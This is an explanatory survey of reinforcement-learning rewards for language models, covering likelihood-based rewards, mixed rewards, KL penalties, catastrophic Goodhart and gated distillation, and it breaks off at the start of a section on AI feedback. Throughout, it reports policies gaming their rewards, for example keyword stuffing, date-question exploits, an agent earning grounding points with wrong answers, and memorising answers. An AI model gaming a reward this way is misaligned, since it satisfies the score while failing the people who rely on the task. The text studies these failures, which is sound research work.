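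Hu and colleagues tested this on sentence continuation with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters. The trained policy produced more likely and more varied continuations than standard decoding methods such as beam search, even when those methods used five times as much computation. This does not establish that the sentences were better, because the policy also learns the scorer's errors.

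## Training experiments that reward the likelihood of a known answer

A reward based on a teacher's log-probabilities favours text to which the teacher assigns high probability, whether or not the text is correct. If the training data pair each question $x$ with a good reference answer $a^{*}$, the reward can depend on that answer instead. The policy writes reasoning $z$ about the question, and the reward measures how likely $a^{*}$ is after that reasoning.

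### Why the form of the reward matters

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th token of an $n$-token reference answer, given the question, the reasoning and the answer's earlier tokens. The table shows four rewards for a hypothetical 300-token proof. Each token has a probability of 0.40 after weak reasoning and 0.45 after better reasoning.

| Reward | Formula | Weak reasoning | Better reasoning |
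|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | about $10^{-119}$ | about $10^{-104}$ |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −274.9 | −239.6 |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.92 | −0.80 |

Both raw probabilities are so small that they round to zero as standard 32-bit numbers. Even in exact arithmetic, their difference would be too small to change the policy. The other three rewards still separate the two pieces of reasoning. The raw probability doesn't have this problem with short answers.

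*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses the raw probability of the known answer as the reward. This gives the same average reward as checking sampled answers for an exact match, but with less noise. If the policy would give the right answer 30% of the time, checking one sampled answer yields either 1 or 0, while VeriFree yields 0.3 every time.

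VeriFree also trains the policy directly on the reference answer, weighted by that answer's probability. A log-probability reward gives this training full weight, however bad the reasoning was. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning ends with a total of seven apples when the correct answer is six, and a log-probability reward still trains the policy to write "6" after it. They suspect that this encourages answers that don't follow from the reasoning, but they did not test that explanation separately.

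Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, propose a fifth reward, JEPO, which scores a group of $G$ pieces of reasoning about the same question together:

$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G) = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi(a^{*} \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

The policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer is its average chance across all the reasoning it might write. JEPO estimates the logarithm of that average. A plain log-probability reward instead averages the logarithms, which gives a lower number. JEPO credits each piece of reasoning with the group's score minus the score the group would have without it.

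Suppose four attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. If the reward is the plain log-probability minus the average log-probability of the other three, the best attempt gets +3.73 and the two worst get −2.27 each. With JEPO, the best gets +1.85 and the two worst get −0.28 each. JEPO hardly penalises a failed attempt when another attempt at the same question succeeds.

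In VeriFree, JEPO and *RLPR*, the policy scores itself, so the reward for the same reasoning changes during training. VeriFree and JEPO also train directly on the reference answer, so their rewards can rise because the policy has memorised answers, even if its reasoning is no better. *RLPR*, whose reward uses the mean token probability, updates the policy only on text the policy wrote.

### Results on short answers

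Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They also trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, a model that judges whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with the checker raised it to 65.9%. For the two smaller models, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

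VeriFree rewards only one wording, so if the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads to "1.6" earns little. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of rewards for reasoning, reports that probability rewards in general give too little credit to correct paraphrases. The problem did limited harm in mathematics, where scores rose only slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data.

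*RLPR* has no limit on answer length. It averages the token probabilities of the reference answer, subtracts the score that answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtracted score is the same for every response to a question, so it cancels when the algorithm compares those responses with their average. Any benefit from the subtraction must therefore come from setting negative results to zero, which treats harmful reasoning the same as useless reasoning. *RLPR* also drops questions for which all of the policy's responses earn nearly the same reward.

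After training with *RLPR* on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, up from 40.9%. It averaged 52.6% with a rule-based checker, 52.0% with a checker model, and 49.4% with VeriFree. Llama and Gemma models also improved more with *RLPR* than with the rule-based checker. The gaps between methods are small enough that the choice of grader may affect the comparison. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the same method gets different scores in papers that grade answers differently.

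The form of the reward made a much larger difference. Replacing the mean token probability with the sequence likelihood lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. Both results are below the starting model's scores of 41.4% and 37.6%. A likely reason is that the sequence likelihood, a product of token probabilities, is sensitive to single tokens, which matters more in longer answers.

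People also marked responses to 50 general questions as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the mean-probability reward ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rule-based checker and 69% for the checker model. Rules often reject a correct answer because its wording is unfamiliar. In mathematics, where answers have a more standard form, the rule-based checker reached 95%.

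### A comparison on the same models and data

These papers used different models, data and graders, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta tested the rewards side by side. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B on two sets of mathematics problems with short, checkable answers (MATH and DeepScaleR). They also used two sets with long answers, Alpaca for general instructions and NuminaProof for mathematical proofs. For each short-answer question, the policy wrote 32 pieces of reasoning. The table shows results for Llama on MATH, averaged over two runs.

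| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of reference answer | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Correctness reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.3 | 303 |
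| Supervised training on answers alone | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | none |

With greedy decoding, all the likelihood rewards did about as well as the correctness reward. The largest gap on MATH was 1.6 points, and the ranking of the rewards changed between models and datasets. On DeepScaleR, for example, the log-probability reward scored higher than the correctness reward with Llama (32.4% to 28.6%) but slightly lower with Qwen (37.9% to 38.3%). Each method was run only twice, so small differences are weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

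The log-probability reward gave much better perplexity but worse sampled accuracy, both for the same reason. If the policy lowers a reference answer's probability from 1% to 0.01%, a probability reward falls by only 0.0099, but a log-probability reward falls by 4.6. The policy therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This prevents confident mistakes, but sampling from the full distribution will sometimes pick a less likely answer, which greedy decoding never does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe that sampling explains why log-probability rewards looked weak on MATH in Tang and colleagues' earlier experiments.

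In a smaller comparison with four pieces of reasoning per question, JEPO usually gave higher accuracy than the plain log-probability reward when answers were sampled, but showed no clear advantage under greedy decoding.

### Why the reasoning shrinks when answers are long

On long answers, rewarding the raw probability failed, as expected from the arithmetic, and Llama's perplexity on the reference proofs stayed at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but supervised training without any reasoning reached the same figure. By then, the policy trained with the log-probability reward had almost stopped reasoning, so the method had in effect become supervised training. The policy's average reasoning length fell from 474 tokens to 9 (including about 5 formatting tokens) on proofs, and from 134 to 14 on Alpaca.

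To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the starting model write 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions. Among responses to the same question, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely. The starting model predicted the answer better directly after the question than after its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same question, so it initially pushed the policy towards shorter reasoning. The raw probability showed no such pattern, because most values were close to zero.

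This explains the first drop but not what followed. On MATH, the reasoning also became shorter at first but then grew back, while on proofs it never did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that useful long reasoning may take longer to learn because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. They note two problems with this idea. It does not explain why raw-probability rewards cause no drop on MATH, and it implies that forcing the policy to keep reasoning should eventually help.

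Another possibility is that a long answer, unlike one of a few tokens, gives the model enough room to work things out internally as it writes, so separate reasoning adds little. The paper does not test this, but suggests trying answers of intermediate length.

They also tried three remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning longer, but made the reference answers less likely than they were without the penalty.
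- A penalty for each token below a minimum length had the same result, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens.
- A "warm start" first trained the model to predict reference answers that came after its own reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. Reasoning then settled at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched supervised training.

The warm start supports the idea that the starting model was not used to having reasoning before a long answer. Even after it adapted, the reasoning brought no measurable gain.

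### Longer training on proofs

Tang and colleagues did beat supervised training on proofs when they applied JEPO to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both models gave unseen reference proofs a higher likelihood than models with supervised training did, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that these runs lasted about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. JEPO also needs more computation per pass than supervised training, because it generates several pieces of reasoning for every proof.

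Much of JEPO's progress on proofs came from training directly on the reference answers. Without it, the 70-billion-parameter model improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower likelihood. But on MATH, direct training worked best with a weight close to zero, probably because a higher weight led the policy to memorise answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning before a short answer contains the whole solution, while the reasoning before a proof is only an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof itself.

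Neither group graded the proofs that its models wrote, so these results concern only the likelihood of the reference proofs. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues used about 22,000 mathematics problems. Their checking program could not verify the answers to at least 40% of them. Training with the correctness reward raised accuracy on new problems without making the reference answers more likely. The program accepted any equivalent expression, so the model could improve without moving towards the reference wording. JEPO made the reference answers more likely and, as graded by an AI judge, did slightly better on the problems that the program could not check.

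### Scoring with a slowly updated copy

*NOVER* (2025) uses a separate copy of the policy as the scorer. Every 100 training steps, the copy's parameters move a tenth of the way towards the policy's. The reward is therefore steadier than in self-scoring but still adapts to the policy. For reasoning of $m$ tokens, the score is

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t \log p_t}{n\,(1+\log m)}\right)$$

and lower is better. If the answer's mean log-probability is −1, the score is 1.35 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. The formula therefore favours long reasoning, which works against the shrinkage seen with plain log-probabilities. The method ranks responses to the same question by this score and gives a bonus to those that are both shorter and better-scoring than others. A response earns nothing for either unless its format is correct.

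Training failed in two ways without the copy's updates and the bonus. Some runs produced very long, garbled reasoning, while others shortened it to little more than a keyword for the question's subject. Updating the copy removed most of these failures, and the complete method stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

In *NOVER*, Qwen2.5-7B trained with this method averaged 47.3% on seven sets of tasks that included general reasoning, story writing and translation, compared with 38.9% after supervised training. Meta's apparently weaker results on long answers are not directly comparable, because *NOVER* counted correct responses, with an AI judge grading the open-ended ones, while the Meta group measured the likelihood of reference answers. The method can only reinforce behaviour that the policy already shows. Supervised training did better, 29.7% to 23.4%, on a test in which some questions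 rest on a false premise, because the policy rarely tried refusing to answer.

### Plans for the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, keep the scorer frozen. Their policy reads information about a novel, including a short synopsis of the next chapter, and writes a detailed plan for that chapter. The scorer is the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It measures how much the plan helps to predict the chapter $y$ that the author actually wrote:

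$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, \text{plan})}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here PPL is perplexity. If the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, the improvement $I$ is 1.7%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 from 2% upward. The thresholds need to be this small because plans from the starting model made the real chapter slightly harder to predict on average.

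Since the scorer never changes, a higher reward can only come from a better plan or one that exploits the scorer's weaknesses. The same frozen model also writes the new chapter from the plan, so a plan that scores well should also help it write. The reward depends on how predictable the plan makes the published chapter, so the policy isn't rewarded for bland prose in itself. This avoids the problem Sui found with judging fiction by its likelihood.

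The data came from 30 recent books, four of which were reserved for testing. Readers who worked in creative writing compared pairs of chapters. They preferred chapters based on the trained planner's plans to those written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to those based on an untrained planner's plans 64.7% of the time. The second comparison isolates the effect of the reward, but each comparison had only 20 judgements. If the two planners were equally good, one of them would still get a lead that large by chance more than one time in ten.

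Improvements in perplexity also correlated modestly (0.33) with readers' preferences across 60 comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the untrained planner's chapters for creativity and language. In initial tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any generated one.

### Rewarding the policy's own confidence

Some methods need no reference answer and reward the policy for being confident in its own response. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions, including the response's mean log-probability under the policy and low entropy at each token. The paper shows that all of these sharpen the starting distribution, so training helps only when the model's confident answers are usually right. In its experiments, performance rose and then fell with every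 method, and how soon it fell depended more on the starting model than on the training settings.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports the collapse on programming problems. Between steps 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while training with an ordinary correctness reward kept them at about 5,300. The model also repeated itself more and became more certain without getting better at solving problems.

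He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoids collapse, even when the model's initial preferences are all wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests this is because an update that increases confidence on one problem can push the answers to other problems in the same direction. With more problems, these shared pushes add up and collapse becomes more likely. When the experimenters removed the shared effect, even very uncertain networks did not collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. An entropy bonus also prevented collapse but did not restore accuracy.

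## Rewards that add a likelihood score to other scores

A likelihood score can detect garbled text, but it doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate or a review sounds positive. Designers therefore often use the log-probability to keep the text fluent and add a second score for the task, which comes from a classifier, a set of rules or a correctness check. The combination is a *mixed reward*.

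### What a weighted sum rewards

The usual mixture is a weighted sum, $w\,\ell(y) + s(y)$, where $\ell$ is the likelihood score, $s$ is the task score and $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards a starting model $q$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto q(y)\; e^{\,w\,\ell(y)/\beta}\; e^{\,s(y)/\beta}$$

This is the starting model multiplied by one factor for each score. A high value for one factor can make up for a low value for another. Losing one unit of log-probability lowers the reward as much as losing $w$ units of task score. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens both scores relative to the starting model but doesn't change the trade-off between them.

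Suppose the task is to write a positive hotel review, a classifier scores positivity from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token.

| Response | Mean log-probability | Task score | Reward, $w=0.04$ | $w=0.1$ | $w=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review | −2.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Bland repetition | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Keyword stuffing | −6.0 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.39 | −1.41 |

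The good review scores higher than the repetition if $0.8 - 2.5w > 0.2 - 0.3w$, which requires $w$ below about 0.273. It scores higher than the keyword stuffing if $0.8 - 2.5w > 0.99 - 6w$, which requires $w$ above about 0.054. Even when $w$ is between these values, the ideal policy still writes some bad responses. With $w = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes all three equally often, it writes the keyword stuffing 16% of the time.

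A policy also keeps finding new responses during training. Suppose it finds a grammatical review full of superlatives, with a mean log-probability of −3 and a task score of 0.95. The good review scores higher than this one only if $w$ is above 0.3, but at any such weight the repetition scores higher than the good review. No weight now ranks the good review first, even though the new review has a lower log-probability. Tuning $w$ on the original three responses would not have revealed this problem.

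### Melodies and molecules

An early test of such a mixture used music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They froze one copy as the scorer and trained another with the reward

$$\log p(a \mid s) + r_T(a,s)/c$$

where $a$ is the next note, $s$ is the melody so far and $r_T$ is a score for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key. They chose $c = 0.5$ because the results sounded best. Excessive repetition of a note cost 100 points, which after division by $c$ equals 200 units of log-probability. The frozen network strongly favoured repeated notes, so the likelihood term pulled towards this fault and the rules had to outweigh it.

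In the simplest version, the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63.3% to zero, and the share belonging to a motif rose from 5.9% to 75.7%. In 192 ratings of paired melodies, listeners clearly preferred the trained networks' melodies to the original's.

A run with the rules alone drifted to an average log-probability of −3.65 per note, a probability of about 0.026, as if the network were choosing at random among its 38 possible actions. The mixed runs stayed closer to the original songs. Listeners did not rate the rules-only melodies, so the experiment shows that the likelihood term preserved likelihood, but not that it improved the music.

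Jaques and colleagues also applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters. Chemistry software scored whether a string was valid, how easy the molecule would be to make, and how much it resembled a drug. The policy could exploit these scores by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for short strings and long carbon runs. After training with the penalties, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. The molecules had become simpler and richer in carbon. Carbon was also highly probable under the frozen network, so the likelihood term did not discourage the policy from overusing it.

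### Three rewards for writing questions

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested the parts of a mixture separately. Their model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and trained on three rewards:

- **Fluency** was minus the question's perplexity under a frozen language model.
- **Relevance** came from a classifier that had learned to tell real questions from ones with a swapped name or a mismatched passage.
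- **Answerability** was higher when a question-answering model was more confident about where in the passage the answer lay.

When they combined all three, they used held-out data to tune the weights to 0.2 for fluency and 1 for each of the other two. People then rated questions on 200 passages, with three ratings per question.

| Training reward | Gain in fluency reward | Gain in relevance reward | Gain in answerability reward | Human fluency (1–5) | Human relevance (1–3) | Human answerability (0–1) |
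|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | +1.48 | +0.49 | +0.03 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | +1.06 | +0.61 | +0.04 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Answerability | +1.30 | +0.18 | +0.21 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| All three | +1.57 | +0.61 | +0.49 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

People found the full mixture's questions slightly less relevant than the untuned model's and much less often answerable, although the mixture looks best on the rewards. Training with the relevance reward alone gave the best human ratings for relevance, answerability and fluency.

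The answerability reward did harm because the question-answering model scored questions inaccurately. Many of its training questions asked about dates, so it gave high scores to almost any question that began "what year". After training on this reward, 45.0% of the generated questions were of that kind, up from 11.2%. The model also gave low scores to answerable questions that required comparing two facts. Adding the other two rewards undid only part of the harm.

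The fluency reward had little effect on human ratings, probably because the language model penalised rare names more reliably than bad grammar. The model gave a high score to "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" and a low score to the same faulty question about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi. Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward agrees with human ratings before training on it.

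Weights can also be misleading if the scores have different scales. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to change the style of a sentence, for example from negative to positive. They set the weights by hand to 2.0 for style, 1.0 for keeping the content and 0.5 for fluency. Their fluency score is the plain probability of each token, which barely distinguishes an unusual word from an absurd one. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the reward drops by only 0.005, whereas with a log-probability and the same weight it would drop by 2.3.

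### The KL penalty as part of the mixture

Ordinary training on human preferences also uses a mixed reward, since the KL penalty adds a likelihood score from the starting model. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers only which continuation of a story was happiest or most vivid, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the penalty, a policy trained on a sentiment classifier's score wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which encourages variety, also produced gibberish.

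The penalty keeps the text fluent whatever the other score rewards. A coding error once reversed the sign of the preference reward, but training still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only coherent, sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

### When the penalty fails to limit errors

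Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty's ability to protect against errors in the other score depends on how common very large errors are among the starting model's responses. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

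Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^2$ chance of being above $t$. One response in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand raises its average reward by at least 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.006. Rarer responses can raise the reward more, with a smaller penalty. One response in a trillion has an error above a million, and a policy that writes those one time in 100,000 raises its average reward by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.00015. True quality hardly changes in either case, because nearly all responses are the same as before.

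If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, the one-in-a-trillion responses have errors of only about 28. A model that writes one of them every 100,000 responses adds about 0.0003 to its average reward, so the trick no longer works.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies can be no better than the starting model, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy's error and true quality are instead both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without bound. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. The heavy-tail theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but whether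 training finds them depends on the optimiser.

They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that raised the reward from 0.33 to 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so this exploit would not be worthwhile.

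A log-probability can't produce huge positive errors, because it is never above zero. The difference between two models' log-probabilities, $\log p_A - \log p_B$, has no upper limit, but its upper tail is light if $B$ is the starting model. Responses for which the difference exceeds $t$ are more than $e^t$ times as probable under $A$ as under $B$. Since their total probability under $A$ is at most one, their total probability under $B$ is at most $e^{-t}$.

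The risk in a mixed reward therefore comes from the other score, and adding a likelihood term does little to limit it. A response with a one-in-a-trillion probability under the starting model has a log-probability of about −28, which is negligible if the other score is wrong by a million.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The simplest fix is to rescale the scores so that none dominates just because it varies more. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides each reward by its standard deviation on a small sample of the training data, then doubles the weight of the topic reward. The designer still has to decide how much each quality matters, but the weights are now comparable across scores.

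Many current systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding different rewards together before this normalisation can lose information. Suppose two responses can each earn one point for correct format and one for a correct answer. If the first earns no points, the normalised rewards are −1 and +1 whether the second earns one point or both. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately and then adds them, so the second response gets +1 if it earns one point and +2 if it earns both. A later step rescales the whole batch but preserves this difference. In the paper's tool-calling experiments, both the format and correctness rewards improved more than with GRPO.

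Results are similar for image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training on a preference score alone lowered the score on a checklist of requested details, and vice versa, while training on the two normalised scores together raised both.

In the hotel example, normalising across the three original responses is equivalent to setting $w$ to about 0.14, well inside the window. But the effective weight depends on which responses are in the group. Suppose a group consists of two reviews with task scores of 0.80 and 0.81 and mean log-probabilities of −2.5 and −6. Normalisation turns each pair of scores into −1 and +1, so the two reviews tie, even though the second is only slightly more positive and much less fluent.

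Correlated rewards cause another problem because a weighted sum counts whatever they share more than once. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove the correlation before adding the scores, which is called whitening. This can give one of the original rewards a negative weight. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, this happens to the one with the smaller chosen weight whenever that weight is less than half the other's. In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, whitening did drive down the reward with the smaller weight. With two rewards, the method also reached a lower training reward than *GDPO*, though a small control experiment weakly suggests that a part of the procedure other than whitening caused this.

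### Caps and constraints

A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart because no single response can have an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues stress that the bound must apply to each response. If the designer bounds only the average reward, the policy can still reach that bound with a few extreme responses and otherwise stay unchanged.

It matters which end of a likelihood score is capped. If the hotel scorer gives no extra credit above −2.5, the good review beats the repetition at every weight. It also beats the review crammed with superlatives, as long as $w$ is above 0.3. A lower limit instead weakens the penalty for text that isn't fluent. If no response can score below −4, the good review needs a weight above 0.127 to beat keyword stuffing, compared with 0.054 without the limit.

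*OPOD* (2026), a distillation method for models that handle several kinds of media, uses a lower limit of this type. It measures the teacher's mean log-probability for the student's final answer and raises any value below a threshold to that threshold, so one very improbable token cannot dominate the score.

A constraint sets a minimum for one score instead of an exchange rate between the two. In the hotel example, the rule could be to maximise the task score among responses with a mean log-probability of at least −2.6. This rule selects the good review, which no weighted sum would choose once the crammed review was available. Training will still push the policy towards the limit, so a crammed review at −2.59 would be chosen if the policy found one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a stricter rule, under which a lower-priority reward counts only when responses tie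 on the higher-priority one.

Ziegler and colleagues constrained the policy as a whole. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and automatically adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per step to reach it. This makes runs easier to compare, but Kwa and colleagues argue that it does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed errors. Once a policy reaches the target divergence, it can raise the reward further by making its rare exploits more extreme and lowering quality elsewhere.

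### Counting a score only when another agrees

In a weighted sum, each score adds to the reward regardless of the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an AI agent, describes a reward that summed points for correctness and for grounding answers in retrieved material. The model could earn the grounding points with a wrong answer, and it exploited this. A *gate* prevents this by counting one score only if another passes a test. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines gates with separate normalisation and a veto on images that exploit the reward.

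Log-probabilities are never positive, so a gate that sets a failed response's log-probability score to zero gives it the best possible value. The designer has to shift the scale first, which in the hotel example could be done by adding 6 to every mean log-probability. If the shifted score counts only for reviews with a positivity of at least 0.5, the repetition earns nothing for being predictable, and the good review beats both it and the keyword stuffing at any weight above 0.054. The review crammed with superlatives also passes the gate, so the good review still needs a weight above 0.3 to beat it.

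Several groups have gated on-policy distillation in 2026, using a program that checks whether the student's answer is correct. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) keep a response $y$ for training only if

$$\big(y \text{ succeeds and } \log p_T(y \mid x) > \log \pi(y \mid x)\big) \;\text{ or }\; \big(y \text{ fails and } \log p_T(y \mid x) < \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

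where $p_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. They count a response as a success if its reward is above the average for its prompt. One side effect is that when every response to an easy problem is correct, none is above average and the rule treats them all as failures.

*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule but judges each response by its own correctness. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the gate to single tokens. Tokens more probable under the teacher than under the student keep their positive weights if the whole response is correct and otherwise get zero weight. Tokens with negative weights count only if the response is wrong.

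| Study | Student | Before training | Distillation alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues, up to about 1,000 tokens | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.7% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues, up to about 8,000 tokens | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 21.8% | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 26.3% | 44.3% | 49.4% |
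| Gan and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | 60.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 17.3% | 20.9% | 22.8% |

The figures are averages over each study's main benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The gate helped every student, by between 1.3 and 5.2 points.

It did so even though Gan and colleagues dropped 49% of the responses with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen student and 68% with the DeepSeek student. The teacher gave 94% and 92% of all responses, respectively, a lower probability than the student did, so wrong responses that the teacher favoured made up at most 6% and 8% of the total. At least 88% of the dropped responses must therefore have been correct. Much of the training on the remaining responses consisted of lowering the probability of wrong answers.

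Still, the discarded responses had some training value. When Gan and colleagues trained the larger Qwen student only on responses that the gate rejects, it reached 43.4%, less than a point below ordinary distillation. Lin and colleagues also reversed their token gate, and the student still improved from 42.0% to 44.6%. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a disagreement between teacher and checker does not prove that the teacher's correction is harmful. For example, a solution may be sound until its last line, and the teacher may be right to favour the earlier steps. The method therefore uses correctness to adjust the strength of the teacher's corrections.

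A weighted sum of distillation and correctness should also work in theory. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) expresses both as rewards with a KL penalty towards a common reference model. Adding a correctness reward $c(y)$, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, with weight $\lambda$ then gives the ideal policy

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto p_T(y)\,e^{\lambda c(y)}$$

If the teacher is right 30% of the time and $\lambda = 2$, the ideal student is right 76% of the time. In Lin and colleagues' tests, however, combining distillation with GRPO gave 47.7% for the larger student, no better than distillation alone, and 20.5% for the smaller one, possibly because the teachers had already trained with a correctness reward on the same problem sets, so the extra term added little new information.

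Gating has little effect when the student is almost always wrong. In the Qwen pair whose student collapsed into loops, hardly any responses were correct and most had negative weights, so a gate on whole responses would have kept nearly all of them.

The gate also doesn't protect abilities that the checker doesn't measure. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' shorter runs, the student's score on an instruction-following test fell from 52.1% to 46.3% with ordinary distillation and to 48.6% with the gate, although the teacher scored 84.2%. Training checked whether answers in mathematics and code were right, but not whether the student still followed instructions.

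## Comparisons of AI feedback with human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) usually trains a reward model on preference labels, as training on human feedback does, but an AI judge provides the labels instead of people. The relevant probabilities are those of the judge's verdict, so text is not directly rewarded for being predictable, although AI judges may still favour text that is familiar to them.

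### From two verdict tokens to a reward model

The judge reads a grading instruction, a prompt and two responses, followed by an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". A program reads off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one:

$$P = \frac{p_S(1)}{p_S(1) + p_S(2)}$$

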